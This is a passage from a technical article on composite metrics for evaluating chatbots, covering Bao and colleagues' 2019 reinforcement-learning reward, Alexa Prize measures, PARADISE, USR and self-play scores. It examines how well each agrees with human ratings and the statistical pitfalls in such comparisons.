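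USR-DR(f) ranked the chatbots well on staying on topic but tended to give higher scores to the more repetitive ones. FED detected repetition well, but its scores had no relationship with how interesting people found a chatbot. In Shuster and colleagues' study, Knowledge F1 closely matched human ratings of knowledge but correlated negatively with ratings of engagingness. A metric can therefore measure the quality it was built for quite accurately and still lead to the wrong choice of chatbot, because a chatbot that is good in one respect may be poor in another. The Key-Value Memory Network, for example, was the least repetitive of the ten chatbots but below average at staying on topic.

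Across the ten chatbots, the ratings for repetition and for staying on topic correlated at only 0.12 with each other, but at 0.67 and 0.80 respectively with the overall score. By the formula for composites, the sum of these two standardised ratings would correlate at 0.98 with the overall score. Some of that correlation is automatic because the overall score includes both ratings. A program would have to measure both qualities as well as people do to reach the same correlation.

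## The 2019 experiment in which a composite reward beat the standard metrics

Three years before Ji and colleagues' study, Bao and colleagues built a score meant to measure both repetition and coherence. They used it to train a chatbot, had people compare the chatbot's conversations with those of older systems, and checked which automatic scores agreed best with people's choices.

### Two chatbots that choose what to talk about

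The experiment uses PersonaChat, a dataset of nearly 10,000 chats between people who each played an invented character. Each character is described in a few short sentences, such as "i want to be a chef" or "i am scared of dogs". Bao and colleagues gave each of two chatbots one of these characters and let them talk for eight turns. In the conversations that people later judged, the first line came from the dataset and the chatbots wrote the other seven.

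A chatbot first uses a selection strategy to pick one fact. A decoder, the part of the network that produces text, then turns that fact and the partner's last line into a reply. The strategy calculates two probabilities for each fact, one from the partner's last line, which should be higher for facts that fit it, and one from the earlier conversation, which should be lower for facts that have already come up. The program averages the two and draws a fact at random using the averaged probabilities.

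The decoder learned to write from examples of human conversation that paired each reply with the fact behind it. The researchers then froze the decoder, so that reinforcement learning changed only the choice of facts. Earlier work had suggested that training a decoder on a reward damages its language. RL-DG, a 2016 method with its own composite reward, trains the decoder. In one of the paper's examples, an RL-DG chatbot says it is a chef and then writes "chef" about a dozen times in a row.

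For the reinforcement learning, the program generates 16 conversations to estimate an average reward, b. A conversation with reward R then changes the strategy's parameters in proportion to

(R − b) × Σ ∇ log p(chosen fact | conversation so far)

where the sum runs over the turns and ∇ log p is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that choice more likely. If a conversation scores above average, the strategy becomes more likely to make all the choices in it, including any poor ones. If it scores below average, all of them become less likely. Over thousands of conversations, a poor choice should turn up more often in the low-scoring ones, so its probability falls in the end.

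### How the reward is calculated

The informativeness part keeps three lists, with one entry for each background fact. The activation list aₜ has a 1 for every fact that line t expresses and a 0 for the rest. A program fills it in by looking for keywords. The coverage list vₜ has a 1 for every fact that has come up so far. The repetition list marks the facts in the current line that had already come up before it:

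dₜ = min(aₜ, vₜ₋₁)

where the program takes the smaller of the two numbers for each fact. For a conversation of T turns, informativeness is

r_I = mean(v_T) − Σ mean(dₜ)

Suppose a speaker loves romance books, rents an apartment, wants to be a chef, is scared of dogs and is 32. The following four lines express these five facts.

| Line | Activation | Coverage | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "i want to be a chef" | 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 |
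| "i rent an apartment" | 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 |
| "my apartment is small" | 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 |
| "dogs scare me" | 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 1 1 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 |

By the end, three of the five facts have come up, so coverage is 0.6. One repeat subtracts 0.2, which leaves an informativeness of 0.4. In general, if k of the M facts come up in m mentions, informativeness is (2k − m) ÷ M. Each new fact therefore raises the score by 1/M, and each repeat lowers it by the same amount.

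The third line follows naturally from the second, but it counts as a repeat because it contains "apartment". If the other speaker had asked how big the apartment was, the question would also have received a 0.2 penalty. Keyword matching, like knowledge F1, also ignores what a sentence says about a word. In one of the paper's sample conversations, the character who is scared of dogs says "i have 3 dogs", and a program that matches "dogs" would count the fear as expressed.

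Informativeness does not depend on whether a fact fits the conversation. Zhang and Traum quote a chatbot whose character had just introduced himself as an electrician in Texas. When his partner asked about this, he answered, "I'm a recluse and I build robots." This answer would score well for informativeness because it brings up two facts from his background.

The coherence part is meant to catch such lines. One half of a neural network condenses a line into a list of numbers, and the other half does the same for the conversation so far and the background facts. The network multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for lines that seem to fit. The paper describes the network's layers but not its training examples, so we can't tell which kinds of incoherence it detects.

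The reward is the plain sum of the two parts:

R = Σ r_C,t + r_I

where r_C,t is the coherence score of line t. If the four lines above had coherence scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, the reward would be 2.8 + 0.4 = 3.2.

Over eight turns, coherence can contribute up to 8 points to the reward, while informativeness can contribute at most 1. With ten facts and one mention per turn, informativeness ranges from −0.6, if the chatbots mention the same fact eight times, to 0.8, if they never repeat one. But each part's influence on the reward depends on how much it varies. If coherence totals had a standard deviation of 0.8 and informativeness one of 0.2, and the two were uncorrelated, the reward would correlate at 0.97 with coherence and at only 0.24 with informativeness. Bao and colleagues do not report how much either part varied, so the reward may be mostly a coherence score or, if the network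 gave nearly every line the same score, mostly a count of facts.

### What people preferred

The main baseline was KG-Net, which some of the same researchers had built earlier. It also selects a fact before replying, but it was trained to do so on human conversations rather than with a reward. Three crowdworkers compared the conversations in each of 100 pairs, one from each system, and the majority decided the result. Both conversations in a pair had the same characters and first line.

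| Question | New system wins | KG-Net wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 65 | 17 | 18 |
| Coverage (amount of knowledge expressed) | 58 | 16 | 26 |
| Concise (freedom from repetition) | 47 | 10 | 43 |
| Coherence | 52 | 15 | 33 |

Excluding ties, the new system won 79% of the overall comparisons (95% interval 69% to 87%), a margin too large to be plausibly due to chance.

The sample conversations show what the workers were choosing between. KG-Net's two chatbots keep talking about dogs, and one mentions "3 dogs" early on but ends with "i do not have a dog." The new system's chatbots discuss an apartment, law studies, crime novels and camping, though they change the subject abruptly. One asks about pets and says in the same line that she is a stay-at-home mother, which her background does not mention. The networks were small by later standards, and the experiment took place before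 large language models made fluent conversation routine.

The new system also beat RL-DG by 79 to 12 and Mem-Net, which draws on background facts but tends to give bland answers, by 83 to 9. KG-Net therefore lost by the least, followed by RL-DG and then Mem-Net. Knowledge F1 ranks the systems in the same order, with 0.205 for the new system, 0.169 for KG-Net, 0.094 for RL-DG and 0.033 for Mem-Net, and so does distinct-2. These results don't suggest that a developer needed the composite reward to rank the systems, though there were only four and the workers never compared the three losing ones with each other.

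Bao and colleagues also rebuilt their chatbot with a 12-layer network like the one used by Lost in Conversation, the best-performing team in a contest on the same data. The rebuilt chatbot had a knowledge F1 of 0.30, compared with 0.11 for Lost in Conversation. Bao and colleagues report no human ratings for this pair, although they write that most automatic metrics agree poorly with human judgment.

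### The correlations

To test the reward as a metric, the researchers correlated several scores with the workers' overall verdicts on the new system and KG-Net. The paper gives Pearson's r without confidence intervals and does not state the number of data points. The intervals below are Fisher intervals that assume 100 independent data points, one for each pair.

| Score | Correlation with overall verdict | 95% interval if n = 100 |
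|---|---|---|
| Composite reward | 0.623 | 0.49 to 0.73 |
| Knowledge recall | 0.516 | 0.36 to 0.65 |
| distinct-2 | 0.490 | 0.32 to 0.63 |
| distinct-1 | 0.441 | 0.27 to 0.59 |
| Knowledge F1 | 0.441 | 0.27 to 0.59 |
| Knowledge precision | 0.048 | −0.15 to 0.24 |

The composite reward accounts for 39% of the variation in the verdicts (r²), compared with 27% for knowledge recall and 19% for knowledge F1. Its correlation with the verdicts is 0.107 higher than recall's and 0.182 higher than F1's. Recall is the better baseline because it measures nearly the same thing as the reward's coverage list, so the reward's lead over recall gives a rough idea of what the repetition penalty and the coherence score add.

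Precision weakened knowledge F1's agreement with the human ratings here. In the earlier study of conversational question answering, precision agreed with human judgements and recall did not, but those raters were judging whether a passage supported the answer. Bao and colleagues' workers were judging, among other things, how much information the chatbots exchanged. Precision is a poor guide to that amount, because it is high both for a conversation that covers one fact and little else and for one that covers every fact and little else.

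### Why the reward might really be better

Each part of the reward measures something that the standard metrics miss. The knowledge metrics don't account for repetition. Distinct-n falls when a chatbot repeats words, but it is unrelated to the background facts. None of these metrics detects whether one line follows from another. If someone shuffled the lines of a conversation, only the coherence score would change. Knowledge F1 and distinct-1 would stay the same, and so would informativeness, which counts mentions regardless of order.

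ConvAI2, the contest that Lost in Conversation entered, offers independent support for the idea that people care about such things. It compared automatic and human evaluations of chatbots on this kind of persona conversation. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge ConvAI2* reports that the two correlated to some extent, but that the automatic evaluations missed qualities that only show over several turns, in particular the balance between asking and answering questions. The reward does not measure that balance either, though it does score whole conversations, partly on how each line fits the ones before it.

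The size of the gain is also believable. If informativeness alone correlated with the verdicts at 0.516, as knowledge recall did, and coherence had the same spread but was uncorrelated with informativeness, then by the formula for composites, coherence would need a correlation of only 0.37 with the verdicts for the sum to reach 0.623. A learned coherence score from 2019 could plausibly have reached that.

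The reward's correlation of 0.623 may understate how well it did. The majority verdict of three workers contains some error, and the paper does not report how often the workers agreed. If the verdicts had a reliability of 0.6, the correlation without that error would be 0.80. Pearson's r is also limited because each result can only be a win, a tie or a loss. With outcomes split 65, 18 and 17, a score with a bell-shaped distribution that ranked all the pairs perfectly would reach only about 0.81. Both limits also apply to the standard metrics, so allowing for them improves every figure in the table but doesn't change which score comes first.

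### Reasons to doubt the comparison

The workers' instructions favoured the reward. The paper defines the overall question as a general preference with "a joint consideration of effective information exchange and coherent interaction", which are the reward's two parts. The other three questions, on coverage, repetition and coherence, each match one of its ingredients. Workers who had to think about these qualities for every pair probably gave them more weight than they would have if asked only which conversation was better.

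Bao and colleagues wanted conversations in which both sides get to know more about each other, and it was reasonable to ask raters about that goal. With these instructions, though, the correlation shows that the reward measures its designers' goal better than knowledge F1 does, which was never meant to measure coherence. People judging by their own standards might have cared more about humour, warmth, or whether a chatbot asked them anything. Also, nobody in the 2019 experiment talked to a chatbot. The workers read conversations between two programs, whereas Zhang and Traum recommend testing chatbots of this kind in live conversation with the people they are for.

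Another problem is that one of the two systems had trained on the reward, so its conversations tended to have higher rewards than KG-Net's. People also preferred its conversations, by 65 to 17. How much this inflates the correlation depends on how the researchers turned votes into numbers, which the paper does not describe.

Each of the 200 conversations may have been scored 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If so, given the new system's 65 wins, 18 ties and 17 losses, a dummy score that gives 1 to each of its conversations and 0 to each of KG-Net's would correlate with the verdicts at 0.53. That is higher than the correlation for any of the standard metrics, even though the dummy uses only the name of the system. The pooling problem is severe here because reinforcement learning had made the composite reward behave partly like the dummy. The difference between the systems also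 raises the correlation for knowledge recall somewhat, since the new system averaged 0.206 and KG-Net 0.161, but neither system was trained to maximise knowledge recall.

The researchers may instead have used 100 pairs and correlated the difference between the two conversations' rewards with the outcome of the comparison. If they always subtracted KG-Net's reward from the new system's, the dummy would give the same difference for every pair and could not correlate with the outcome. The reward could then reach 0.623 only if the new system's lead in reward was larger in the pairs it won than in those it lost. That would be much stronger evidence. The paper's one-sentence description fits either method.

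Training on the reward could also have weakened its agreement with human ratings, since a chatbot that maximises a score may find ways to raise it that people don't like. Freezing the decoder limited this risk, because the chatbot could choose different facts but could not learn to write strange sentences.

The paper gives no correlation for informativeness or coherence alone, so the experiment cannot show that combining them helped. If the coherence network alone correlated at 0.62, the count of facts would have added nothing. Bao and colleagues could have calculated both correlations, since the reward is the sum of the two parts.

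The researchers also didn't test the reward on a second set of ratings. A held-out test matters less here than for a reward with fitted weights, because the sum has none. But a designer can still try several versions of a reward and keep the one that looks best, and the paper doesn't say whether this happened. The researchers had 200 more judged pairs, from the comparisons with RL-DG and Mem-Net, but didn't use them for the correlations.

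### Is 0.623 significantly higher than 0.516?

Overlapping confidence intervals cannot establish whether two correlations differ, and neither can checking whether each one differs from zero. García‐Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, gives an example from a study of 73 programming students. Their grades correlated significantly with the ratio of two finger lengths on the right hand (−0.22) but not on the left (−0.13), yet a direct test found no significant difference between the two correlations (p = 0.46).

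The direct test was the Williams test, which compares two correlations that share a variable, here the human verdict. With r_a for the composite reward's correlation with the verdicts, r_b for the other metric's, r_ab for the correlation between the two scores and n for the number of data points,

t = (r_a − r_b) × √((n − 1)(1 + r_ab)) ÷ √(2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (r_a + r_b)²(1 − r_ab)³/4)

K = 1 − r_a² − r_b² − r_ab² + 2 × r_a × r_b × r_ab

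The result follows a t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom if the true correlations are equal. With 100 data points, the two-sided cutoff is again 1.98.

A given difference between two scores' correlations with human ratings is easier to establish when the scores are closely related. An unusual batch of conversations will then shift both correlations by about the same amount, so much less of the difference between them will be due to luck.

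Bao and colleagues do not report how closely their reward correlated with the other metrics, so the table gives t for three possible correlations, again assuming 100 data points.

| Composite reward compared with | Scores unrelated | Scores correlate at 0.5 | Scores correlate at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge recall (0.516) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| distinct-2 (0.490) | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| distinct-1 or knowledge F1 (0.441) | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.6 |

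The lead over knowledge F1 is significant if the two scores are at least moderately correlated. The lead over recall is significant only if the composite reward and recall correlate above about 0.77. Both go up when more facts appear, but if coherence dominates the sum, the reward may have little to do with recall, and the lead could easily be luck. A one-sided test, which checks only for improvement, has a lower cutoff of 1.66, and the lead over recall would pass it if the scores correlated above about 0.67.

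The 200 results are not independent, because when one conversation in a pair wins, the other must lose. If the researchers had entered all 200 conversations separately, using n = 200 in the formula would have exaggerated the evidence.

Graham and Baldwin (2014) had already examined this problem in machine translation. In *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*, they applied the Williams test to metrics from a 2012 contest, where papers usually presented a higher correlation with human judgment than BLEU's as proof of a better metric. Only 34% of the comparisons with BLEU showed a significant improvement, and no metric significantly beat BLEU for every language pair. The metric with the highest correlation for Spanish to English was not significantly better than the next four. Bao and colleagues published their comparison five years later without such a test.

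*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) points out that the Williams test assumes normally distributed variables, which verdicts with only three possible values are not. García‐Pérez simulated ten tests for comparing correlations of this kind and recommends the Williams test over the others. With normally distributed data, it wrongly reported a difference in close to 5% of samples, as it should. With some other distributions its error rate hardly changed, but with heavily skewed data the rate moved far from 5%, and larger samples made this worse. The values of t in the table are therefore rough, and one slightly above 1.98 is only weak evidence of a difference.

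Resampling avoids the assumption. A program draws 100 pairs at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, then recalculates both correlations and records the difference. After a few thousand rounds, the spread of these differences shows how uncertain the original difference was. Drawing whole pairs also accounts for the dependence between a winner and its loser. *The illusion of a perfect metric* describes a study that resampled ratings of summaries in this way and found wide intervals around the metrics' correlations. Doing the same for the composite reward would require the individual verdicts and scores, but the paper on the 2019 experiment prints only the totals.

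### Later rewards of the same kind

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with new ratings. Several groups built similar rewards, but they tested whether training on the reward produced a better chatbot, not whether the reward matched human ratings of individual conversations.

*You Impress Me* (2020) also has two chatbots with characters talk to each other, and rewards them for human-sounding language, coherence and what each speaker learns about the other's character. It rewards questions too, because a question can bring out a fact several turns later. Bao and colleagues' informativeness score gives credit for a question only if the question itself contains a keyword.

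*Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts* (2020) chooses its reward weights more carefully. The reward has four parts, for agreement with the character, staying on topic and two aspects of fluency, and the researchers tried several sets of weights on a tenth of the PersonaChat training data. A balanced combination gave the highest F1 for word overlap with the human replies. A chatbot trained only for agreement with its character kept repeating the word "hunting" from its description. This is some evidence that the parts of such a reward work better in combination, but the researchers chose the weights by word overlap, which agrees poorly with human ratings of open-ended conversation.

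A reward may agree closely with human ratings without combining several hand-picked qualities. *Ensemble-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots* (2019) scores a conversation by adding one point for each reply that a human wrote at that point in the conversation and subtracting one for each reply picked at random from elsewhere. The paper reports that this reward correlates highly with judges' ratings. However, random replies are easy to spot, so a high correlation on conversations full of them is less impressive than one on conversations between two working chatbots.

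The closest later experiment is by Cai, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning as Conversation*. Their chatbot acts as a teacher that has read a short passage and tells a student about it. It trains by talking to a second chatbot, and its reward is a weighted average of coverage and coherence. Coverage is how much each new line raises the conversation's word overlap with the passage. Coherence is the score from a network trained to tell a conversation's real next line from later lines.

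Cai and colleagues tested each part of the reward alone, which the 2019 paper had not done. They compared four versions of the teacher, and 24 people talked to all four about each of four passages, without seeing the passages. The participants then rated each conversation from 0 to 3 and took a short quiz, trying to fill in missing words from the passage using what the chatbot had told them. The table gives the average rating and the share of quiz questions answered correctly.

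| Training reward | Wikipedia | News | Research abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.84, 30% | 1.87, 28% | 1.40, 31% |
| Coverage only | 2.12, 46% | 2.37, 59% | 1.96, 58% |
| Coherence only | 2.34, 33% | 1.93, 40% | 1.25, 25% |
| Both | 2.37, 39% | 2.53, 53% | 2.09, 52% |

The version trained on both parts had the highest rating for every kind of text. It beat the better of the two single-part versions by 0.03, 0.16 and 0.13 points, but each average came from only 32 conversations, and there was no significance test for the differences. As in 2019, the scoring rules also favored a chatbot trained on both qualities, because raters started from 3 points and took one off if the conversation was uninformative and another if it was incoherent.

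The quiz is less open to this objection because it measures what people learned. The coverage-only version had the highest quiz scores on all three kinds of text, 6 or 7 percentage points above the version trained on both. It often copied sentences from the passage regardless of what the student had asked, which is irritating in conversation but does convey the facts.

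## Other composite scores tested against human ratings

Researchers both before and after Bao and colleagues have combined several measurements of a conversation into one score. Most reported closer agreement with human ratings than the standard metrics achieve. The combined score may agree better because each part measures something the others miss, because the weights suit the particular ratings, or because one part would beat the standard metrics by itself. Distinguishing these explanations requires reporting the correlation with human ratings for each part and for the combined score, and testing on conversations that were not used to set the weights. The chatbots in these tests date from 2020 or earlier and were far weaker than current ones.

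### A reward with hand-picked weights

Jiwei Li, who had introduced distinct-n the year before, also led the work on an early reward for open-ended conversation. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, wanted to discourage replies that bring a conversation to a halt. Their reward for a reply a has three parts. The first, ease of answering, is

r₁ = −(1/8) × Σ (1/N_s) × log p(s | a)

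where s runs over eight stock phrases such as "I have no idea", N_s is the number of words in the phrase, and p(s | a) is the probability that a language model would answer a with that phrase. A reply scores well if the stock phrases are unlikely answers to it. The second part, information flow, is

r₂ = −log cos(h₁, h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the lists of numbers with which the network represents the speaker's previous line and the new one. The cosine is 1 if the lists point in the same direction. A cosine of 0.9 gives a score of 0.11, and a cosine of 0.5 gives 0.69, so the speaker gains by moving on to something new. The third part, coherence, is

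r₃ = (1/N_a) × log p(a | last two lines) + (1/N_q) × log p(q | a)

where q is the partner's last line, and N_a and N_q are the lengths of a and q in words. The first term is higher if the reply is a likely one, and the second if the reply makes the partner's line easy to guess. The reward is then

r = 0.25 r₁ + 0.25 r₂ + 0.5 r₃

The paper gives no reason for these weights. As with the Baidu reward, the weights alone do not show how much each part matters.

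Three judges per item compared the chatbot trained on this reward with an earlier version that had not had this training.

| Comparison | New version wins | Earlier version wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of single replies (500 items) | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Which single reply is easier to answer (500 items) | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Quality of five-turn conversations between two chatbots (200 items) | 72% | 12% | 16% |

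Training on the reward clearly produced conversations that people preferred. But Li and colleagues did not correlate the reward with the judges' choices, so the experiment cannot show whether conversations with higher rewards are usually better. They also didn't train on each part of the reward separately, so one part could have produced the whole improvement. The new version had a lower BLEU score (1.28) than the earlier one (1.44), even though people preferred its conversations.

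The reward also failed to prevent some repetition. Two of the trained chatbots sometimes asked each other's name and age over and over. The reward's information flow term compares a line only with the same speaker's previous line, so a speaker who alternates between two questions largely avoids the penalty. Bao and colleagues later used this method as their RL-DG baseline.

Cercas Curry, Hastie and Rieser (2017), in *A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems*, concluded that rewards for whole conversations were mostly hand-crafted and not grounded in human perceptions. They also describe a reward whose designers first measured how engaged people were when talking to a chatbot secretly played by a person. This reward combines the length of the conversation, the number of consecutive turns on one topic and the number of different words. Amazon soon had the data to check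 such measures against real users.

### Equal votes in the Alexa Prize

The Alexa Prize was a contest in which sixteen university teams built chatbots for Amazon's voice assistant. After a conversation, the user rated from 1 to 5 how they felt about speaking with that chatbot again. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018) uses millions of these conversations and hundreds of thousands of ratings. The table gives each measure's correlation with the user ratings.

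| Measure | Correlation | Requires human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement ratings from recruited users | 0.93 | Yes |
| Share of incoherent replies | −0.88 | Yes |
| Median duration of conversations | 0.81 | No |
| Consecutive turns on one subject | 0.73 | No |
| Average frequency of topics | 0.37 | No |
| Evenness across subject areas | 0.24 | No |
| Number of different topic words | 0.07 | No |
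| Combined score | 0.66 | Partly |

The combined score agreed with user ratings less well than four of its parts did, including one that only measures time. It should have had an advantage, since two of its ten criteria are average user ratings. The paper's sample calculation suggests why it did worse. A chatbot gets one point for each criterion on which it comes within the margin of error of the two chatbots that users rated highest. The number of topic words, which is almost unrelated to the ratings, therefore counts as much as the share of incoherent replies. Pass-or-fail scoring also discards the size of the differences. In the sample, bots 4 and 5 each get four points, although bot 5 passes both user-rating criteria and bot 4 fails both.

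If each team's chatbot supplied one data point, the 95% interval around 0.66 runs from 0.24 to 0.87, which is too wide to show that duration is the better measure. A conversation can also run long because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding the user, although Venkatesh and colleagues looked at a random sample and judged this effect negligible. Duration is useful only when the user can leave, so it would not work as a reward for two programs talking to each other for a fixed number of turns.

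The researchers also trained a model on about 60,000 conversations to predict individual ratings from the words used, the duration, the number of turns and similar features. Its predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.35. This figure is not comparable with the 0.66, because it concerns single conversations, each rated by one user, and users differed widely in what they liked. The paper does not describe how the researchers separated training and test conversations. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* reports that the framework came with no code, data or trained models, so outsiders could not check either result.

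### Letting user satisfaction set the weights

Regression avoids giving a useless measure the same weight as a good one. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) proposed it for telephone systems that look up information such as train times. The paper begins by comparing two agents that confirm a traveller's request in different ways. In its invented data, agent A checks each detail separately and gets 79.5% of the details right, while agent B checks as it goes along and gets 59% right. Corrected for chance with kappa, success is 0.78 for A and 0.56 for B. But A takes 23 utterances in the sample dialogues and B takes 10, so which agent is better depends on how much users care about accuracy compared with speed.

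PARADISE estimates this from user satisfaction. With κ for task success, c₁, c₂ and so on for costs such as the number of turns, and N for standardising a measure,

performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

A linear regression of users' satisfaction ratings on the measures gives α and the wᵢ. The invented example below uses the number of correct details instead of kappa to keep the arithmetic short.

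| Conversation | Correct details (of 4) | Turns | Satisfaction | Predicted satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 4 | 3.5 |

Correct details average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and turns average 15 with a standard deviation of 5. The regression gives

performance = 2 × N(correct details) − 0.5 × N(turns)

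and adding the average satisfaction of 6 gives the predictions in the last column. Suppose one new agent averages 3.5 correct details in 22 turns and another 3 correct details in 10 turns. The first scores 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.3 and the second 2 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Users should prefer the second, although it makes more mistakes.

Walker and colleagues illustrated the method using only hypothetical data. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* applied it to real users of TOOT, a train-timetable system. The best combination of speech-recognition quality, task success and elapsed time accounted for 55% of the variance in the satisfaction ratings it was fitted to, equivalent to a correlation of 0.74. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports a harder test, in which researchers fitted the weights on one system and applied them to others. The predictions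 were much better for TOOT than for ANNIE, a voice-dialling system, and the method could not distinguish between groups of users.

### Why fitted weights look better than they are

In the invented example, the formula accounts for 94% of the variation in satisfaction. That means very little, because the regression chose two weights and a constant to suit just four ratings. If k measures have no relationship at all to the ratings of n conversations, a regression will still account for an average share of

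k ÷ (n − 1)

of the variation in those ratings. With two measures and four conversations, this is two thirds.

Fitting a regression finds the combination of measures that best predicts the ratings in the sample. Part of that relationship will recur in new ratings, but the rest is chance, such as three generous raters happening to get the conversations with the most questions. The regression fits both parts, so it matches the ratings used for fitting too closely and predicts new ones less well than it could.

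The table shows roughly how large the effect is for ten measures whose ideal weights would give a correlation of 0.50. The estimates are based on standard approximations for linear regression and hold only if the new conversations are of the same kind as the old ones.

| Conversations used for fitting | Correlation on those conversations | Correlation on new conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
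| 100 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

With 50 conversations, the fitted composite would seem to beat a single metric that correlates at 0.45, but it would do worse on new data. With 500 conversations, the problem nearly disappears.

Trying many measures and keeping those that agree best with the human ratings also fits the composite to those ratings, even if all the weights are equal.

New chatbots may have faults that the rated chatbots did not, and collecting more conversations with the same chatbots does not solve this problem. If every rated chatbot was fluent, the regression would give fluency almost no weight, and the composite would overrate a new chatbot that wrote gibberish. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* warns that metrics trained on ratings may adapt too closely to the topics and chatbots in the data. Only ratings of chatbots outside that data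 can show whether this has happened.

### USR and its parts

*USR* (Mehri and Eskenazi, 2020) reports enough detail to compare a composite with its parts. Six dialogue researchers rated replies to 60 conversation openings from each of two datasets, Topical-Chat and PersonaChat, with three raters per reply. They scored whether each reply was understandable, natural, relevant to the conversation, interesting and based on the supplied fact, and then gave an overall score. A regression on the five quality ratings predicted the overall scores with a Spearman correlation of 0.97. This agreement is partly to be expected, because the instructions asked raters for their overall impression "given your answers above".

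USR keeps the weights from this regression but replaces the human quality ratings with automatic scores. One comes from a language model that estimates how likely each word of the reply is. The others come from two retrieval networks trained to tell the real next line of a conversation from a random one. One network takes the conversation and the fact as input, and the other takes only the fact.

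The table shows correlations with the overall rating of single replies. Each cell contains one Pearson and one Spearman coefficient, in the order used in the paper's main tables. The appendix prints the same numbers with the two labels swapped, so it is unclear which coefficient is which.

| Score | Topical-Chat | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|
| USR (composite) | 0.42, 0.42 | 0.47, 0.41 |
| Retrieval network, conversation and fact | 0.32, 0.41 | 0.48, 0.61 |
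| Retrieval network, fact only | 0.14, 0.32 | −0.05, −0.05 |
| Language model | 0.31, 0.33 | 0.08, 0.08 |
| METEOR | 0.34, 0.39 | 0.25, 0.27 |
| BERTScore (base version) | 0.32, 0.35 | 0.17, 0.15 |
| F1 against the recorded reply | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.14, 0.12 |

On Topical-Chat, USR's composite score correlates with human ratings more strongly than its best component does, by 0.09 on one coefficient and 0.02 on the other. On PersonaChat, the best component has the higher correlation on both, by 0.01 and 0.20. The abstract gives USR's correlation on PersonaChat as 0.48, but the table lists that figure for the retrieval network alone. Four of the composite's five inputs on PersonaChat came from this network. The fifth came from the language model, which was almost unrelated to the overall ratings there and may have diluted the score.

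The weights are fairly safe from overfitting because they come from a regression on five human ratings per reply, over a few hundred replies, that never used the automatic scores. But Mehri and Eskenazi chose the best automatic score for each quality separately on each dataset, using the same human ratings they then used to test USR. They don't mention setting aside any ratings for the test.

USR also ranked the systems in the same order as the human ratings on both datasets, a system-level Spearman correlation of 1.0. However, Topical-Chat had only five systems and PersonaChat four, and one "system" in each was a person writing new replies, who scored far above the chatbots. A metric that orders four systems at random matches the human order one time in 24. F1 also matched it on PersonaChat, despite correlating very weakly with ratings of single replies.

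USR was much less consistent on conversations and chatbots that its developers had not used, and its correlation with Ji and colleagues' live ratings was slightly negative. USR's developers had cautioned that it might not work for chatbots that pick their replies from existing lines, and most of the chatbots Ji and colleagues tested worked this way.

### A chatbot that talks to itself

A stricter way to test fitted weights is to leave out one whole chatbot at a time. Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, collected 565 ratings from people who had each chatted with one of 12 chatbots for at least three turns. The researchers measured about ten features of each conversation. Some reflected mood, such as how positive the user's messages were and how often the user typed "ha". Others were how similar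 in meaning the two sides' messages were, whether the chatbot asked questions, and how many words the user wrote. The researchers set the features' weights by regression on the quality ratings.

To score a chatbot without users, a program feeds the chatbot's replies back to it as if they came from a partner. The program generates 100 ten-turn conversations this way, measures the same features and applies the weights. The weights for each chatbot came only from ratings of the other 11. With this many ratings and so few features, chance patterns should have had little effect on the weights, and the researchers found that the weights barely changed from one chatbot to the next.

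The resulting score correlated with average human ratings of the 12 chatbots at more than 0.7 for quality and more than 0.8 for empathy, while the paper reports correlations below 0.5 for older metrics. With 12 chatbots, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.7 is 0.21 to 0.91. The comparison with older metrics is also doubtful, because the average quality ratings correlate at well above 0.5 with the other scores the paper reports for the same chatbots.

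| Score for each chatbot | Correlation with average quality, all 12 | Six trained on film scripts | Six trained on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding average | 0.87 | 0.62 | −0.06 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | −0.85 | −0.41 | −0.58 |
| 1 if trained on Reddit, otherwise 0 | 0.83 | – | – |

The figures below 0.5 may therefore be correlations across single conversations, which are usually lower than correlations across averages. If so, the composite's advantage comes at least partly from using averages rather than single conversations.

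The last row of the table is a dummy score that uses only the name of the training data. People preferred all but one of the Reddit chatbots to every film-script chatbot, so any score that separates the two groups will correlate highly with the ratings. Leaving out one chatbot when fitting the weights does not prevent this, because the weights are still partly based on five others trained on the same data. A better test would leave out all six at once.

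Ghandeharioun and colleagues report that the user's sentiment alone agreed with the ratings better than the older metrics did. They also warn that some features mean something different when a chatbot talks to itself. For example, staying close to what the partner said is a good sign with a human partner, but in self-play it can mean that the chatbot is repeating itself.

### Scores learned from scrambled conversations

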